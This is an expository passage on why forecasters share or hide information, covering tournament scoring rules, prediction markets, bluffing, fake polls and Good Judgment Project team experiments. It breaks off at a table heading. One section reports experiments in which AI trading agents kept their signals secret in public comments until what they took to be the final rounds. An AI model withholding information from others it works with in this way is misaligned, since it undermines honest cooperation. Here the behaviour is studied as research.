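Under ELF, Ana still has a reason to hide what she knows. Her forecast doesn't affect her rivals' scores, but what she tells them does. If Ben shares and Ana hides, her lead of 0.0375 raises her chance of winning from 50% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.0375, or about 51.9%. Hiding would help her much more if the best score simply won. On one question, with both reporting honestly, she would win 75% of the time.

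ELF rewards skill only weakly. With *n* entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so a perfect forecaster facing 99 people who were completely wrong would win only 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a variant, I-ELF, that runs a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins.

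It also brings back much of the reward for secrecy. The table shows Ana's chance of beating Ben if he always shares, she never does, and the questions are independent. If she shared too, her chance would be 50% in every case.

| How the organiser picks the winner | One question | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best total Brier score | 75% | about 99% |
| ELF | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| I-ELF | 51.9% | about 65% |

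If a prize reliably goes to the more accurate forecaster, it also rewards her for keeping the others less accurate. ELF's guarantee of honest numbers assumes that everyone submits at the same time. If Ben could see Ana's number before choosing his own, she might do better by misleading him.

### Paying for what a forecaster shares

To encourage sharing, organisers have to reward something other than beating rivals. Sempere and Lawsen suggest scoring groups. If Ana and Ben are on the same team, and the organiser scores the average of their forecasts, they expect 0.164 if they hide their signals from each other and a better score, 0.15, if they share, so both want to share. But their team still competes with other teams, so they have the same reason to hide what they know from everyone else.

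Sempere and Lawsen also propose a collaborative scoring rule, in which lower is better:

*S* = *α* × Brier(forecaster) + *β* × Brier(aggregate) − *γ* × Brier(prior).

The forecaster gains when the aggregate, the combined forecast of everyone taking part, improves. Suppose Ben has shared his signal, and the aggregate is the average of his forecast and Ana's. If Ana shares her signal too, she improves the aggregate's expected score from 0.159 to 0.15. Her own forecast is the same either way, so she gains by sharing however small *β* is.

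This works only if the organiser pays each person directly according to *S*. If Ana and Ben instead compete for a fixed prize, with the better *S* earning more, the aggregate's score is the same for both and cancels out. Only the difference between their own Brier scores then matters, so Ana again has a reason to hide what she knows. Direct payment means the organiser can't fix the budget in advance, which Sempere and Lawsen admit funders won't like.

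A simpler approach is to pay for good comments from a separate prize pool. Metaculus' *The AI Fermi Prize* (2019) was an early version, with rounds of about two weeks and prizes for comments that improved forecasts of AI progress. The Metaculus (2025) contest for undergraduates, sponsored by the research organisation RAND, set aside $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for commentary. RAND's judges chose the best comments for clarity, substance and usefulness to decision-makers. If the leading forecaster would have won 21% of the accuracy money, and sharing lowered her total score by a tenth, she would lose about $230. A commentary prize could easily cover that loss if she won one.

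Judges may also reward a good argument that leaves out important evidence. The Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament with $5,000 in prizes, has a separate fund for the ten best comments, and no one can keep winning once they have reached $750. A comment can win even if its forecast points the wrong way, as long as the reasoning is strong. This protects people who argue well for a view that turns out wrong, but it also lets Ana win with an elegant argument that omits the court filing that convinced her.

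In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) tried to measure usefulness instead of judging it. Participants in the Cup could link questions whose answers bear on each other. For each participant who did, Metaculus created an AI forecaster that used that person's links. It then divided $5,000 according to how well these AI forecasters did against one that used no links. This is close to another of Sempere and Lawsen's proposals, to separate the people who gather information from the people who forecast, so that the gatherers lose nothing by sharing. But the payment covers only links between questions, and what helps an AI forecaster may not help a human one.

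Organisers can also limit how long forecasters benefit from secrecy. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), the forecasts standing on 17 January decide who gets the $10,000 in prizes, although the questions run through the year. After that date, Ana can publish everything she knows without hurting her chance of a prize, because later forecasts affect only the site's own leaderboards. But she also has no financial reason to keep looking for new evidence.

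### What AI entrants have to disclose

Metaculus asks more of AI forecasters than of people, requiring explanations in its tournaments for bots, which are programs that forecast with no human involved in individual forecasts. Under the rules in its 2024 *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, a forecast counted only if the bot also posted a rationale. Metaculus didn't score the rationales, so a bot could satisfy the rule with a poor one.

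Under the rules Metaculus published for the first $30,000 tournament, each bot posted its rationale as a private note, which Metaculus made public after the question closed. Questions stayed open for only 24 hours, and only the forecast standing at the close counted, so rivals couldn't use the rationale to improve their own forecasts on that question.

The delay did the public very little harm because it lasted a day at most, but the same rule would do more harm in most human tournaments. On a question open for nine months, it would keep the reasons secret until they were no longer useful, unless the organisers also set an early deadline for scored forecasts.

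Rivals who read hundreds of a bot's published rationales may still work out how it searches and reasons. Metaculus was more cautious about methods, and said it did not want to force everyone to disclose their prompts and designs because it hoped that people with proprietary systems would enter. To claim a prize, makers had to supply either their code or a description of how the bot worked. By 2026, according to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, they also had to let its staff inspect their code. An inspector can check that no human is making the forecasts, and the bot's methods need not be published.

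Given the choice, the top bot makers mostly kept their code private. Metaculus reported that the winner of the spring 2026 tournament was not open source, though its maker published an overview naming the news services and AI models it used. The best open-source bot came eleventh. Metaculus presented the winner's description as the maker's own account and declined to attribute the bot's success to any part of it.

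The organisers also survey entrants about how their bots work. The survey was once compulsory only for prize winners, but Metaculus' *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* extended the requirement to everyone who had entered the previous season, and made anyone who didn't complete it ineligible for the next season's prizes. The rules for summer 2026, which offered another $50,000 in prizes, kept that condition. After the spring tournament, in which outside entrants ran 111 bots, Metaculus received 58 responses. It published in full the bot makers' answers about what others should learn from their experience.

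## Do prediction markets bring private information out?

In a tournament, Ana gains by keeping her signal from Ben. In a prediction market, she earns nothing from it until she trades, and her trades move a price that Ben can see, so part of what she knows becomes public even if she never explains it. How much becomes public, and how soon, depends on how the market pays her and how her evidence combines with other people's.

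### Paying for each improvement

On an ordinary exchange, Ana can bet only if somebody takes the other side, and on an obscure question there may be nobody. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a way around this called the market scoring rule. The market always has a current probability, and anyone may replace it with their own. Once the outcome is known, the sponsor pays each trader according to how much better their forecast scored than the one it replaced, or collects money from them if it scored worse. Traders therefore make money on average if they improve the forecast and lose money if they worsen it.

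Each trader pays what the previous trader receives for their forecast, so all payments except the first and last cancel out. The sponsor pays only for the difference between the starting forecast and the final one, however many people trade. Sponsors should expect to lose money, but their subsidy lets informed people profit even when there are no uninformed traders to win money from.

Suppose the sponsor uses the Brier score and starts the price at 50%. Each trader earns the old forecast's Brier score minus the new one's. Ana's signal points to yes, so she moves the price to 75%. This lowers the expected score from 0.25 to 0.1875, so she expects to earn 0.0625. Ben infers her signal from the new price and combines it with his own. He moves the price to 90% if the signals agree and back to 50% if they don't. The expected score falls to 0.15, so he expects to earn 0.0375. On average, the sponsor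 pays a total of 0.10 for a forecast as good as the one Ana and Ben would have made by pooling their signals.

If Ana waits until Ben has traded, she earns 0.0375 instead of 0.0625, so she does better by trading first. Lying doesn't help her either. If her signal points to yes but she moves the price to 25% and Ben believes her, she loses 0.1875 on the false forecast and earns 0.16 by correcting the price after he trades, a net loss of 0.0275.

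Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, prove a general result that gives these figures quickly. It implies that, under the Brier score, an honest trader's expected profit is the average squared distance she moves the price. Ana always moves it by 25 points, so her expected profit is 0.25², or 0.0625. Ben moves it by 15 points when the signals agree and by 25 when they don't, and the squares of his moves average 0.0375.

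### The logarithmic price formula

Hanson favours the logarithmic score over the Brier score. One reason is that with the logarithmic score, a bet on rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday doesn't change the market's probability of rain on Monday. In practice, traders in such a market buy and sell contracts with a program that always quotes a price. The Good Judgment Project ran markets of this kind with play money. If traders held *y* contracts on yes and *n* contracts on no, a yes contract paying $100 cost

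$100 × *e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)).

The number *b* determines how hard it is to move the price, and the project set it at 250. A new market starts at $50. Atanasov and colleagues calculate that buying 100 yes contracts moves the price to $59.87, at an average cost of about $55 each. Another 100 would move it to $69.

Someone who believes the probability is 75% should keep buying until the price reaches $75. Raising the price from $50 to $75 takes about 275 contracts at an average of $63 each, or more than $17,000 in total. Each trader in the project started with $10,000, and spending all of it on one question would have moved the price only to about $66. A trader's budget therefore limits how much of her information the price reflects. With a smaller *b* she could have moved the price further, but so could anyone who was mistaken or trying to mislead.

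The project also tested the formula against an ordinary exchange, where traders post offers to each other. It randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to one kind of market or the other and ran 147 questions on both. The automated market maker gave more accurate prices, especially in the early days of a question and on questions with few traders, when someone on an ordinary exchange would struggle to find anyone to bet against.

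### When nobody wants to go first

The race to trade early depends on what kind of evidence Ana and Ben have. Suppose they each flip a fair coin in private, and the event happens if exactly one coin lands heads, and not otherwise. If Ana sees heads, the event depends on Ben's coin, so her probability is still 50% and she has no reason to trade. Ben has no reason to trade either, so the price stays at 50%, even though their two coins together determine the answer.

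Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, use this example to show that people can agree completely without having pooled what they know. They also prove that if people's signals are independent given the outcome, as in the original example with Ana and Ben, little is left to learn from combining their evidence once everyone agrees.

Fair coins are a special case, because seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of the event. Suppose instead that each coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. The event then starts at 48%. If Ana sees heads, she thinks it is 40% likely, and if she sees tails, 60%. Trading on this reveals her coin to Ben, who then knows the answer and can move the price to 0% or 100%.

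| Evidence | Expected profit from trading first | Expected profit from trading last |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent signals, each right 75% of the time | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Two coins, each with a 60% chance of heads | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

With the coins, whoever trades last earns 25 times as much, so Ana and Ben would each prefer to wait for the other.

Chen and Waggoner call signals substitutes if each becomes less valuable once you have the other, and complements if each becomes more valuable. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes because both can indicate bad weather. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close together, but neither is much help in predicting rain on its own.

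"Informational Substitutes" proves that traders in a market scoring rule reveal what they know as soon as they can when their signals are substitutes, and wait as long as they can when their signals are complements. This holds in every equilibrium, where no trader could do better by changing only her own strategy. The proof assumes that traders can infer each other's signals from the prices that honest trades produce. It also requires a strict definition of substitutes, under which even a partial or blurred version of one signal makes the other less valuable.

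Real evidence is often a mixture of substitutes and complements. A trader might have read a public report that others have also read, and know a private detail that matters only in combination with something a stranger knows. She would want to trade on the report quickly and hold back the detail. Chen and Waggoner also found that an organiser cannot always choose a scoring rule that turns a given set of signals into substitutes, which would remove the reason to wait.

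Even when Ana's and Ben's signals are substitutes, Ana hurries only because Ben might trade first. Unlike Metaculus's scoring, a market scoring rule pays the same for an improvement in the forecast whenever it comes. If Ana is the only person who knows something, she can trade on it an hour before the market closes, and the sponsor pays her as much as it would have months earlier, even though the information comes too late to use.

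### Bluffing

Under a market scoring rule, a trader does best to report her true belief if she ignores how the report will affect her later trades (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009, *Gaming Prediction Markets*). Someone who trades more than once may do better by misleading other traders and then correcting the price.

Ana lost money by lying about the direction of her signal, but exaggerating can be profitable. Suppose Ben doesn't know how good her evidence is. Her signal points to yes, and she moves the price to 95% instead of 75%. Ben trusts that price and moves it to about 98% if his signal also points to yes, or to about 86% if it points to no. Ana can tell from his trade what he saw, so she moves the price to its correct level, 90% or 50%. Over the two trades she expects to earn about 0.076, compared with 0.0625 for an honest trade, and Ben's expected profit falls from 0.0375 to 0.024.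 Until Ana's second trade, everyone else sees a price that is too high.

The trick fails if Ben knows that Ana's signal is right only 75% of the time, because he won't believe any price above 75% based on her signal alone. It works when traders can see that someone has moved the price but not how strong her evidence is, as is usual in an anonymous market.

Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, give the conditions needed to rule out this kind of behaviour under a market scoring rule. Traders must take part in a fixed order. Each must trade only once and influence others only through that trade, and each must expect that listening to others won't reduce her profit. Open markets normally break the first two conditions, since people trade when they like and talk outside the market. Ghoneim and Williamson also design markets that reward honesty without these conditions.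 The sponsor could lose more money in these markets, but they show that no smaller extra loss would work.

### Does the information come out in the end?

Bluffing and delay matter less if the price is right by the time the market closes, and Ostrovsky (2012) proved that for many contracts it will be. In his model, a limited number of traders each know part of the answer and trade repeatedly until a fixed closing time. If the contract is what he calls separable, then even if the traders are all trying to outwit each other, the price in every equilibrium approaches the value they would agree on if they pooled everything they knew.

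Roughly, a contract is separable if traders can't all be satisfied with the same price while the answer is uncertain. The contract on exactly one head is not separable, since with fair coins Ana and Ben are both satisfied with 50%. A contract that pays only if both coins land heads is separable. Anyone who sees tails knows it is worthless, and anyone who sees heads thinks it might pay, so no single price can satisfy both. Someone will always trade until the answer is clear from the price.

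The theorem guarantees that the information comes out by the close, but not that it comes out early. This guarantee also depends on exactly who knows what. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in traders' private information can stop a contract from being separable. Their remedy is to let traders buy further signals. As those signals get cheaper, nearly all contracts come to reveal what the traders know. In the coin example, when the price is stuck at 50%, Ana would gain 0.25 by learning how Ben's coin landed, so she has a strong reason to find out.

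Traders also have to reason as the theory assumes. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that when traders have only a vague idea of the probabilities and dislike that vagueness, separable contracts can fail to reveal what the traders know. In such markets, the starting price, which an uninformed market maker sets, can also influence the final price. Their experiments confirmed both effects.

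Ostrovsky's result also assumes an automated market maker, whereas many betting sites use order books, in which traders post offers for others to accept. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (Groeger, 2016) gives an example of how an order book can mislead. Informed traders all believe that an event will happen, and some careless traders will sell yes contracts at any price below 25 cents. If the informed traders buy at those prices, every recorded trade is below 25 cents, and a newcomer would conclude that the event is unlikely. The example assumes that the informed traders don't push the price up by outbidding each other.

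Groeger looked for signs of agreement among the 4,452 traders in the betting site PredictIt's market on the 2016 Republican caucus in Iowa, using the market's complete order records. If the traders had been learning from each other, they should have moved towards similar positions as the vote approached, and trading should have slowed. Instead, trading jumped near the end and few traders changed sides. Many were still betting against the eventual winner, Ted Cruz, in the last ten days. The late jump may only mean that more people were paying attention. The lack of switching is stronger evidence that traders weren't treating other people's trades as information, though this was a single market on an unusual race.

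### What the experiments find

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows exactly what information traders had, so it is hard to say how much of it reached the price. Some early results were encouraging. Hanson cites markets inside Hewlett-Packard that beat the company's official sales forecasts six times out of eight, although a market no better than the official forecasts would do at least that well by chance about one time in seven.

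In an experiment, the researcher gives traders their information and can compare the final price with what they collectively knew. Page and Siemroth (2021) did this for 664 experimental markets from five earlier studies. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis 2026), they found that prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the private information. Since the traders used the public information well, inattention can't be the main problem. The information missing from prices was mostly what individual traders knew and others had to infer from their trades.

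Private information also seems to come from few people. Galanis describes a 2024 study of real markets that used the logarithmic rule, in which Bossaerts and colleagues identified informed traders from their trading alone. These traders were a small minority, and markets with them forecast better than markets without them.

Galanis tested whether AI agents can work out what others know from a price. He ran 4,076 markets, each with three agents who traded in turn under the logarithmic rule. Three yes/no signals decided the answer, and the agents together always had enough information to be certain of it. He varied how hard it was to infer what the others had seen.

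| Puzzle | What each agent sees | When the contract pays | Actual signals | Median price on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own signal | At least two signals are yes | All yes | Almost 1 |
| Medium | Its own signal | All three are yes | Two yes, and the last agent's is no | Almost 1 |
| Hard | Its own signal | All three are yes | All yes | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two are yes | All yes | 0.50 |

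In the easy puzzle, the first agent sees a yes and should move the price to 75%. The second agent can infer from this price that the first saw a yes. Since it also sees a yes, it knows that the contract will pay.

The very hard puzzle requires agents to learn from other agents' decisions not to move the price. The contract pays out only if exactly two of the three signals are yes. Each agent sees that the other two signals are yes, so it knows that either two or three are yes and puts the probability of a payout at 50%. The first agent leaves the price at 50%. If it had seen two no signals, it would have moved the price to zero, so everyone now knows that it saw at least one yes. The second agent also leaves the price at 50%. If the third signal had been no, the second agent could have worked out that exactly two were yes and moved the price to 100%. The third agent can therefore conclude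 that its own signal is yes, which makes all three yes and the contract worthless. In the median market the agents did not reach this conclusion, and the final price was no better than a coin toss.

All four contracts are separable, so perfectly rational traders would have solved every puzzle. The results therefore measure how well agents reason about each other. Human subjects have a similar limit, since most manage no more than two steps of this reasoning. Galanis repeated the test in April 2026 with the most capable models then available. These models did better than the earlier ones on the three easier puzzles but not on the hardest, where 16.7% of their markets ended within ten cents of the truth, compared with 18.7% for the earlier models. The newer models were less often confidently wrong and more often stuck near 50%. Models released since then may do better.

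In half of the market designs, the agents could post public comments, which had no measurable effect on accuracy. Each agent also wrote a private explanation of every trade. These averaged 83.5 words, against 40 for the public comments, and were longer on average in 99% of the markets with comments. Galanis calls this hoarding information, but length is a crude measure of hoarding, because an agent can reveal everything it knows in a short sentence.

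A more direct test used an AI model to judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or lied about it. The agents were most secretive in the first round. They shared more in rounds three, six and nine, the possible last rounds across the experiment, even when they knew their own market would run for nine. They didn't share more on their own last turns, when honesty would not have hurt them. This suggests that the agents knew in general to keep secrets until the end, but didn't recognize when the end was.

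The agent that traded last also did best. On average, it made about £20, while the first two lost about £58 and £100 of their £1,000. Even with perfect reasoning, the last agent would have earned the most. In puzzles like these, as with the biased coins, trading first mostly helps the agents who trade later.

### Fake polls and pushed prices

People can also profit by planting false information. In July 2017, a pollster called Delphi Analytica reported that the musician Kid Rock led a sitting Michigan senator by 30% to 26%. Its website was only weeks old, and journalists couldn't establish that anyone had conducted the poll. Sempere and Lawsen cite this poll and others from an outfit called CSP Polling as fake polls that misled people betting on elections.

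A market scoring rule doesn't remove the incentive to mislead other traders. Suppose Ana has no signal but publishes a fake poll that looks as informative as a real one. Traders believe it and move the price from 50% to 75%. Ana knows the poll is worthless, so she moves the price back to 50% and expects to earn 0.0625, the same as she would have earned from a genuine signal. The sponsor pays nothing extra, because her profit comes from the traders who believed the poll. Under the scoring rule she has to correct the price to collect this profit, but on an exchange she could buy at 50 cents, publish the poll, sell at 75 and leave the price wrong.

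Somebody who wants to influence opinion may trade at a loss instead of faking evidence. If 50% is right, a trader who pushes the price to 75% under the Brier rule loses 0.0625 on average, and whoever pushes it back gains that amount. In the Good Judgment Project's markets, buying 100 contracts at a correct starting price of $50 would have moved the price to $59.87 and lost the buyer about $500 of play money on average. Informed traders can therefore expect to profit from correcting a manipulation, but they have to recognise it and have spare money to trade against it.

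In a field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 prediction markets to move the prices, and Galanis reports that the effect was still there 60 days later. The trades contained no information, but other traders couldn't know that. A sudden rise might come from someone who had just learned something important, so a cautious trader with no better evidence has good reason not to trade against it. In Galanis's own experiment, though, starting the price at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 made no detectable difference overall, because agents who could work out the answer moved the price to it from any starting point. The starting price mattered only in the hardest puzzle, where the price reached the answer in few markets.

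### What a price leaves out

A market price shows how far traders have moved it but not why. If it jumps from 50% to 75%, an observer can't tell whether someone read a court filing, believed a fake poll, or traded on their employer's secrets. Other traders can't tell either, and that affects the price.

Suppose Ana moves the price to 75%, and Ben's evidence also points to yes, but he can't tell whether they read the same report. Like an aggregator who sees only their two forecasts, he does best to settle on about 81%. The market then closes at a price that is too high if they read the same report and too low if they didn't. If Ana had also posted a link to her report, Ben would have known whether to leave the price at 75% or move it to 90%.

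Ana has no reason to post the link before Ben trades. The market pays her for moving the price to 75%, but not for an explanation that would let Ben move it to the right price. If she can trade again, she has a reason to keep the link to herself, because she may be able to work out what Ben knows from his trade and collect the rest of the money.

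## Does sharing make forecasts more accurate?

Posting Ana's link would help only if Ben read it and gave it the right weight, and groups often fail to do either. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, cite laboratory studies in which people discussing a question failed to look for facts that only one of them had. People in groups can also adopt a view just because others hold it. A few experiments have tested how much sharing helps, and some separate sharing reasons from sharing numbers.

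### Working alone, seeing numbers or talking

Mellers and colleagues ran one of these experiments inside the Good Judgment Project. In the first season, from September 2011 to April 2012, they randomly assigned about 1,600 people to one of three arrangements. Some worked alone without seeing anyone else's forecasts. Others worked alone but could see the spread of the crowd's probabilities. The rest joined teams of up to 25, with an online forum where they could share articles, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's. Team members still submitted their own forecasts, and the forum didn't summarise their numbers. So the teams mostly shared reasons, while the second group saw only numbers.

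People who saw the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than people who did not, and teams were more accurate still. The two gains in accuracy were about the same size. In the second season the project dropped the arrangement in which people saw only the crowd's numbers, and teams again beat individuals. The research group AI Impacts quotes Philip Tetlock, who ran the project with Barbara Mellers, as saying that the teams' average advantage over individuals was 23%.

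Some of that advantage may not come from sharing. The project gave team members extra training in how to explain a forecast and criticise someone else's. It also ranked the teams against each other, which may have made people work harder. Within teams, members who commented more tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was only about 0.2, and keen forecasters probably research more and comment more.

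### Easy questions and late forecasts

The volunteers chose which questions to answer and when, so they could score well by picking easy questions and forecasting just before the answer became clear. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first two seasons with a statistical model meant to separate a forecaster's ability from these choices. The benefit of working in a team mostly shrank or disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

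Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that choosing questions and timing forecasts are skills that accurate forecasters need. That is reasonable if the aim is to find good forecasters. But a forecast that becomes accurate in June doesn't help someone who has to decide in March.

The original analysis guarded against some of this. Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with others on the same question, so picking easy questions wouldn't have helped much. Teams also kept their lead when the researchers adjusted for when people first forecast and how often they updated. Team members may still have stuck to questions they knew something about, since they answered fewer questions than people working alone. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with her critics in which everyone answers every question in the same period, so forecasters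 couldn't choose which questions to answer or when.

### What the best teams did

*What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) followed 982 forecasters through the second and third seasons. Ordinary teams did only slightly better than individuals. The top teams, made up of superforecasters, did far better than both, but that could just be because their members were already good forecasters.

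Horowitz and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity, comparing forecasters who narrowly qualified for a top team with those who narrowly missed. The two groups were about equally skilled, so the invitation is the likely cause of any later difference in accuracy. The next season, the invited forecasters were more accurate by 0.265 standard deviations (standard error 0.035), roughly the difference between a median forecast on a question and one that beats 60% of the others. The invited group includes people who declined, so the comparison probably understates the effect of joining.

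But along with the chance to talk with one another, invited forecasters received training, the title of superforecaster and unusually able teammates. Superforecasters also worked harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question in the second season, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams.

Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, even after Horowitz and colleagues controlled for training and top-team status. The gain levelled off once about 40% of members commented. Commenting was also more evenly spread in top teams, where the most active member usually wrote three to six times as many comments as the average member. In ordinary teams, the ratio was at least eight on about half the questions.

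They also used a computer model to sort the comments by topic. In top teams, forecasts tended to be more accurate when a comment both responded to teammates and gave evidence or a calculation. Comments that did only one of these had no such link with accuracy. One of the two results behind this finding falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so it is suggestive at best.

In one of the comments they reproduce, a forecaster estimated the chance that a market price would reach 105. A simple random-walk model gave about 14%, and option prices implied about 10%. The forecaster linked to a document and added, "My calculations are not the most rigorous so pls critique". Teammates could therefore check the inputs as well as dispute the estimates.

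Members did not have to agree at the end of these discussions, and each submitted their own forecast. They used pseudonyms and had no appointed leader. Medical Xpress (2015) quotes Mellers as saying that this kind of teamwork "protects dissent".

### Teams against markets

Traders in a prediction market see a price rather than each other's reasons, so comparing markets with teams is another way to test how much sharing reasons improves accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues made this comparison on 136 questions in the project's fourth season. The table shows the project's scores halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, with the published figures in brackets.

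| | Teams, with a statistical aggregate | Market with an automated market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.078 (0.156) | 0.087 (0.173) |
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.102 (0.203) | 0.108 (0.215) |

Who made the forecasts mattered more than which system they used. Superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters by about 0.022, a gap far too large to be chance, even though there were fewer than a third as many superforecasters. Teams beat markets by about 0.007, which could be chance. The data fit anything from a team lead of 0.017 to a market lead of 0.002, so they don't show that the two systems are equal.

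Part of the teams' lead may also come from extremizing (moving probabilities closer to 0 or 1), which Atanasov and colleagues did to the team forecasts but not to the market prices. When they applied the same correction to the superforecasters' market, its score improved from 0.087 to 0.081, close to the teams' 0.078. The traders seem to have had nearly as much information as the teams, but their prices were too close to 50%.

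The project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters, but not superforecasters, to teams or markets. Of the 107 superforecasters who were already active, 85 chose to work in teams, and new ones mostly went to the system that resembled their old one. If people do better in a system they like, this might have helped the teams a little.

The ten superforecaster teams competed with each other, and the project discouraged them from sharing information between teams. Atanasov and colleagues found that a simple average of the forecasts from two teams, 24 to 28 people, scored 0.088, while an average of all ten scored 0.083. So the other teams' forecasts added little, perhaps because the teams had found much the same evidence. But the project didn't test what the teams would have gained by reading each other's reasons.

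Another of the project's experiments shows that a price can leave out some of what traders believe. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019, *Are markets more accurate than polls?*) studied 535 people trading on 113 questions on an ordinary exchange. Each trader had to state a probability before confirming an order. The combined probabilities scored 0.105 and the prices 0.114 (lower is better), a gap that could be chance. But a plain average of the two also scored 0.105 and was reliably better than the prices alone. Both forecasts came from the same people looking at the same information, so their trades hadn't put everything they knew into the price.

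### When other people's numbers make a crowd worse

Mellers and colleagues measured how accurate each person's forecasts were. But the average of many forecasts can become less accurate even as the individual forecasts become more accurate, which matters to anyone who relies on the average.

Suppose three analysts estimate a company's earnings per share. Working separately, the first is 4 cents too high and the other two are 2 cents too low, so their average is exactly right. Now suppose they forecast in turn, and each after the first moves halfway from her own estimate to the average of the earlier forecasts. The first is still 4 cents too high, the second is 1 cent too high, and the third is a quarter of a cent too high. Two forecasts have improved and none has got worse, but the average is now 1.75 cents too high because the first analyst's error has spread to the other two forecasts.

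Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found this pattern on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Estimize normally showed users the current average and everyone's individual forecasts. In 2015, they worked with Estimize to hide this information from randomly chosen users on randomly chosen stocks. These users could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours by another user who could see everything.

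Individual blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a cent per share, but their average was more accurate in 62 of 103 earnings announcements. If the two methods were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur about one time in 40.

Blind users saw the hidden information as soon as they submitted a forecast, and could then revise it. In a pilot with 13 announcements, the average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones ten times, less accurate twice and equally accurate once. The differences were small, under a cent a share in 11 of the 13 cases. The largest was nearly three cents, for the drug company Gilead, and in that case the revised forecasts were more accurate.

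Estimize was convinced, and in November 2015 it began hiding other people's forecasts until users had made their own. Over the next year its average forecast beat Wall Street's 64.1% of the time, up from 56.7% for the same stocks before the experiment. This comparison isn't randomised, so other changes could have contributed. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

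Estimize users followed influential members, although Da and Huang found that these members were no more accurate than others. Users followed them even though the site's points system rewarded bold forecasts that turned out to be right.

The effect also appears outside finance. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues ran an experiment with 144 people on simple estimation tasks. Even mild exposure to others' answers made the group's estimates less diverse without making them more accurate.

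Seeing other people's estimates doesn't always do harm. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how much influence is concentrated in a few people and how the group's first estimates are spread. For example, a few wild guesses can pull the average so far off that everyone would do better to follow a typical member.

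Talking in teams may also help individuals more than it helps the crowd. According to AI Impacts, Tetlock estimated that teams of ordinary forecasters beat the wisdom of the crowd by about 10%, compared with their 23% lead over individuals. The crowd's average probably already included part of what team members learned from each other, but the 10% lead suggests that sharing reasons can improve an aggregate too.

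### Correcting for reasons that nobody pooled

When forecasters haven't shared their reasons, a statistician can partly make up for it by extremizing their average. The formula that Atanasov and colleagues used turns an average probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ).

Here *a* is the power applied to the odds. With *a* = 2, for instance, 60% becomes 69%.

For Ana and Ben, the right power was the number of independent signals. This holds for any number of forecasters who start from 50% and reach the same forecast independently. The project needed a power of only 1.5 for more than 400 ordinary forecasters in teams, so most of the evidence was probably common to many of them.

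Dana and colleagues used an extremizing power of 2 for their traders' stated beliefs. The project used a lower power for ordinary teams, and superforecaster teams needed a lower one still. One would expect this order if good discussion leaves fewer reasons unshared, though the forecasters and seasons differ.

Extremizing is also only one part of a good aggregate, and in Dana and colleagues' data it was the smallest.

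| How Dana and colleagues combined the traders' beliefs | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.142 |
| Only the most recent 20% | 0.125 |
| Also giving more weight to people with good records | 0.109 |
| Also extremizing, with *a* = 2 | 0.105 |

The same correction did not improve the market's prices in this experiment, though it did improve the superforecasters' prices in the fourth season. An aggregator therefore needs past results from a similar group to set the size of the correction.

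The formula can even move the average in the wrong direction, because it treats 50% as the starting point for every question. Suppose an event has a prior probability of 20%, and Ana and Ben each have independent evidence that raises it to 40%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 8/3, so together they raise the odds from 1:4 to 16:9, or a probability of 64%. But extremizing their average of 40% with a power of 2 lowers it to 31%, because 40% is below 50%, even though both forecasters found evidence that the event was more likely. An aggregator who knew the prior could push away from 20% instead, but would see the problem directly if the forecasters shared their reasons.

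Greater confidence also worsens scores when something unexpected happens. In its first season, the project asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian or member of the security forces by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and gradually went lower. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64, and extremizing it to 11% with a power of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.79. Discussion may have had a similar effect, since trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone.

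### What to share, and when

Mellers and colleagues also recorded how accurate people were at different points while a question was open. The table covers first-season questions that stayed open for at least a month, and each figure is an average across the groups with different kinds of training.

| When people made the forecast | Alone | Alone, seeing the crowd's numbers | In a team |
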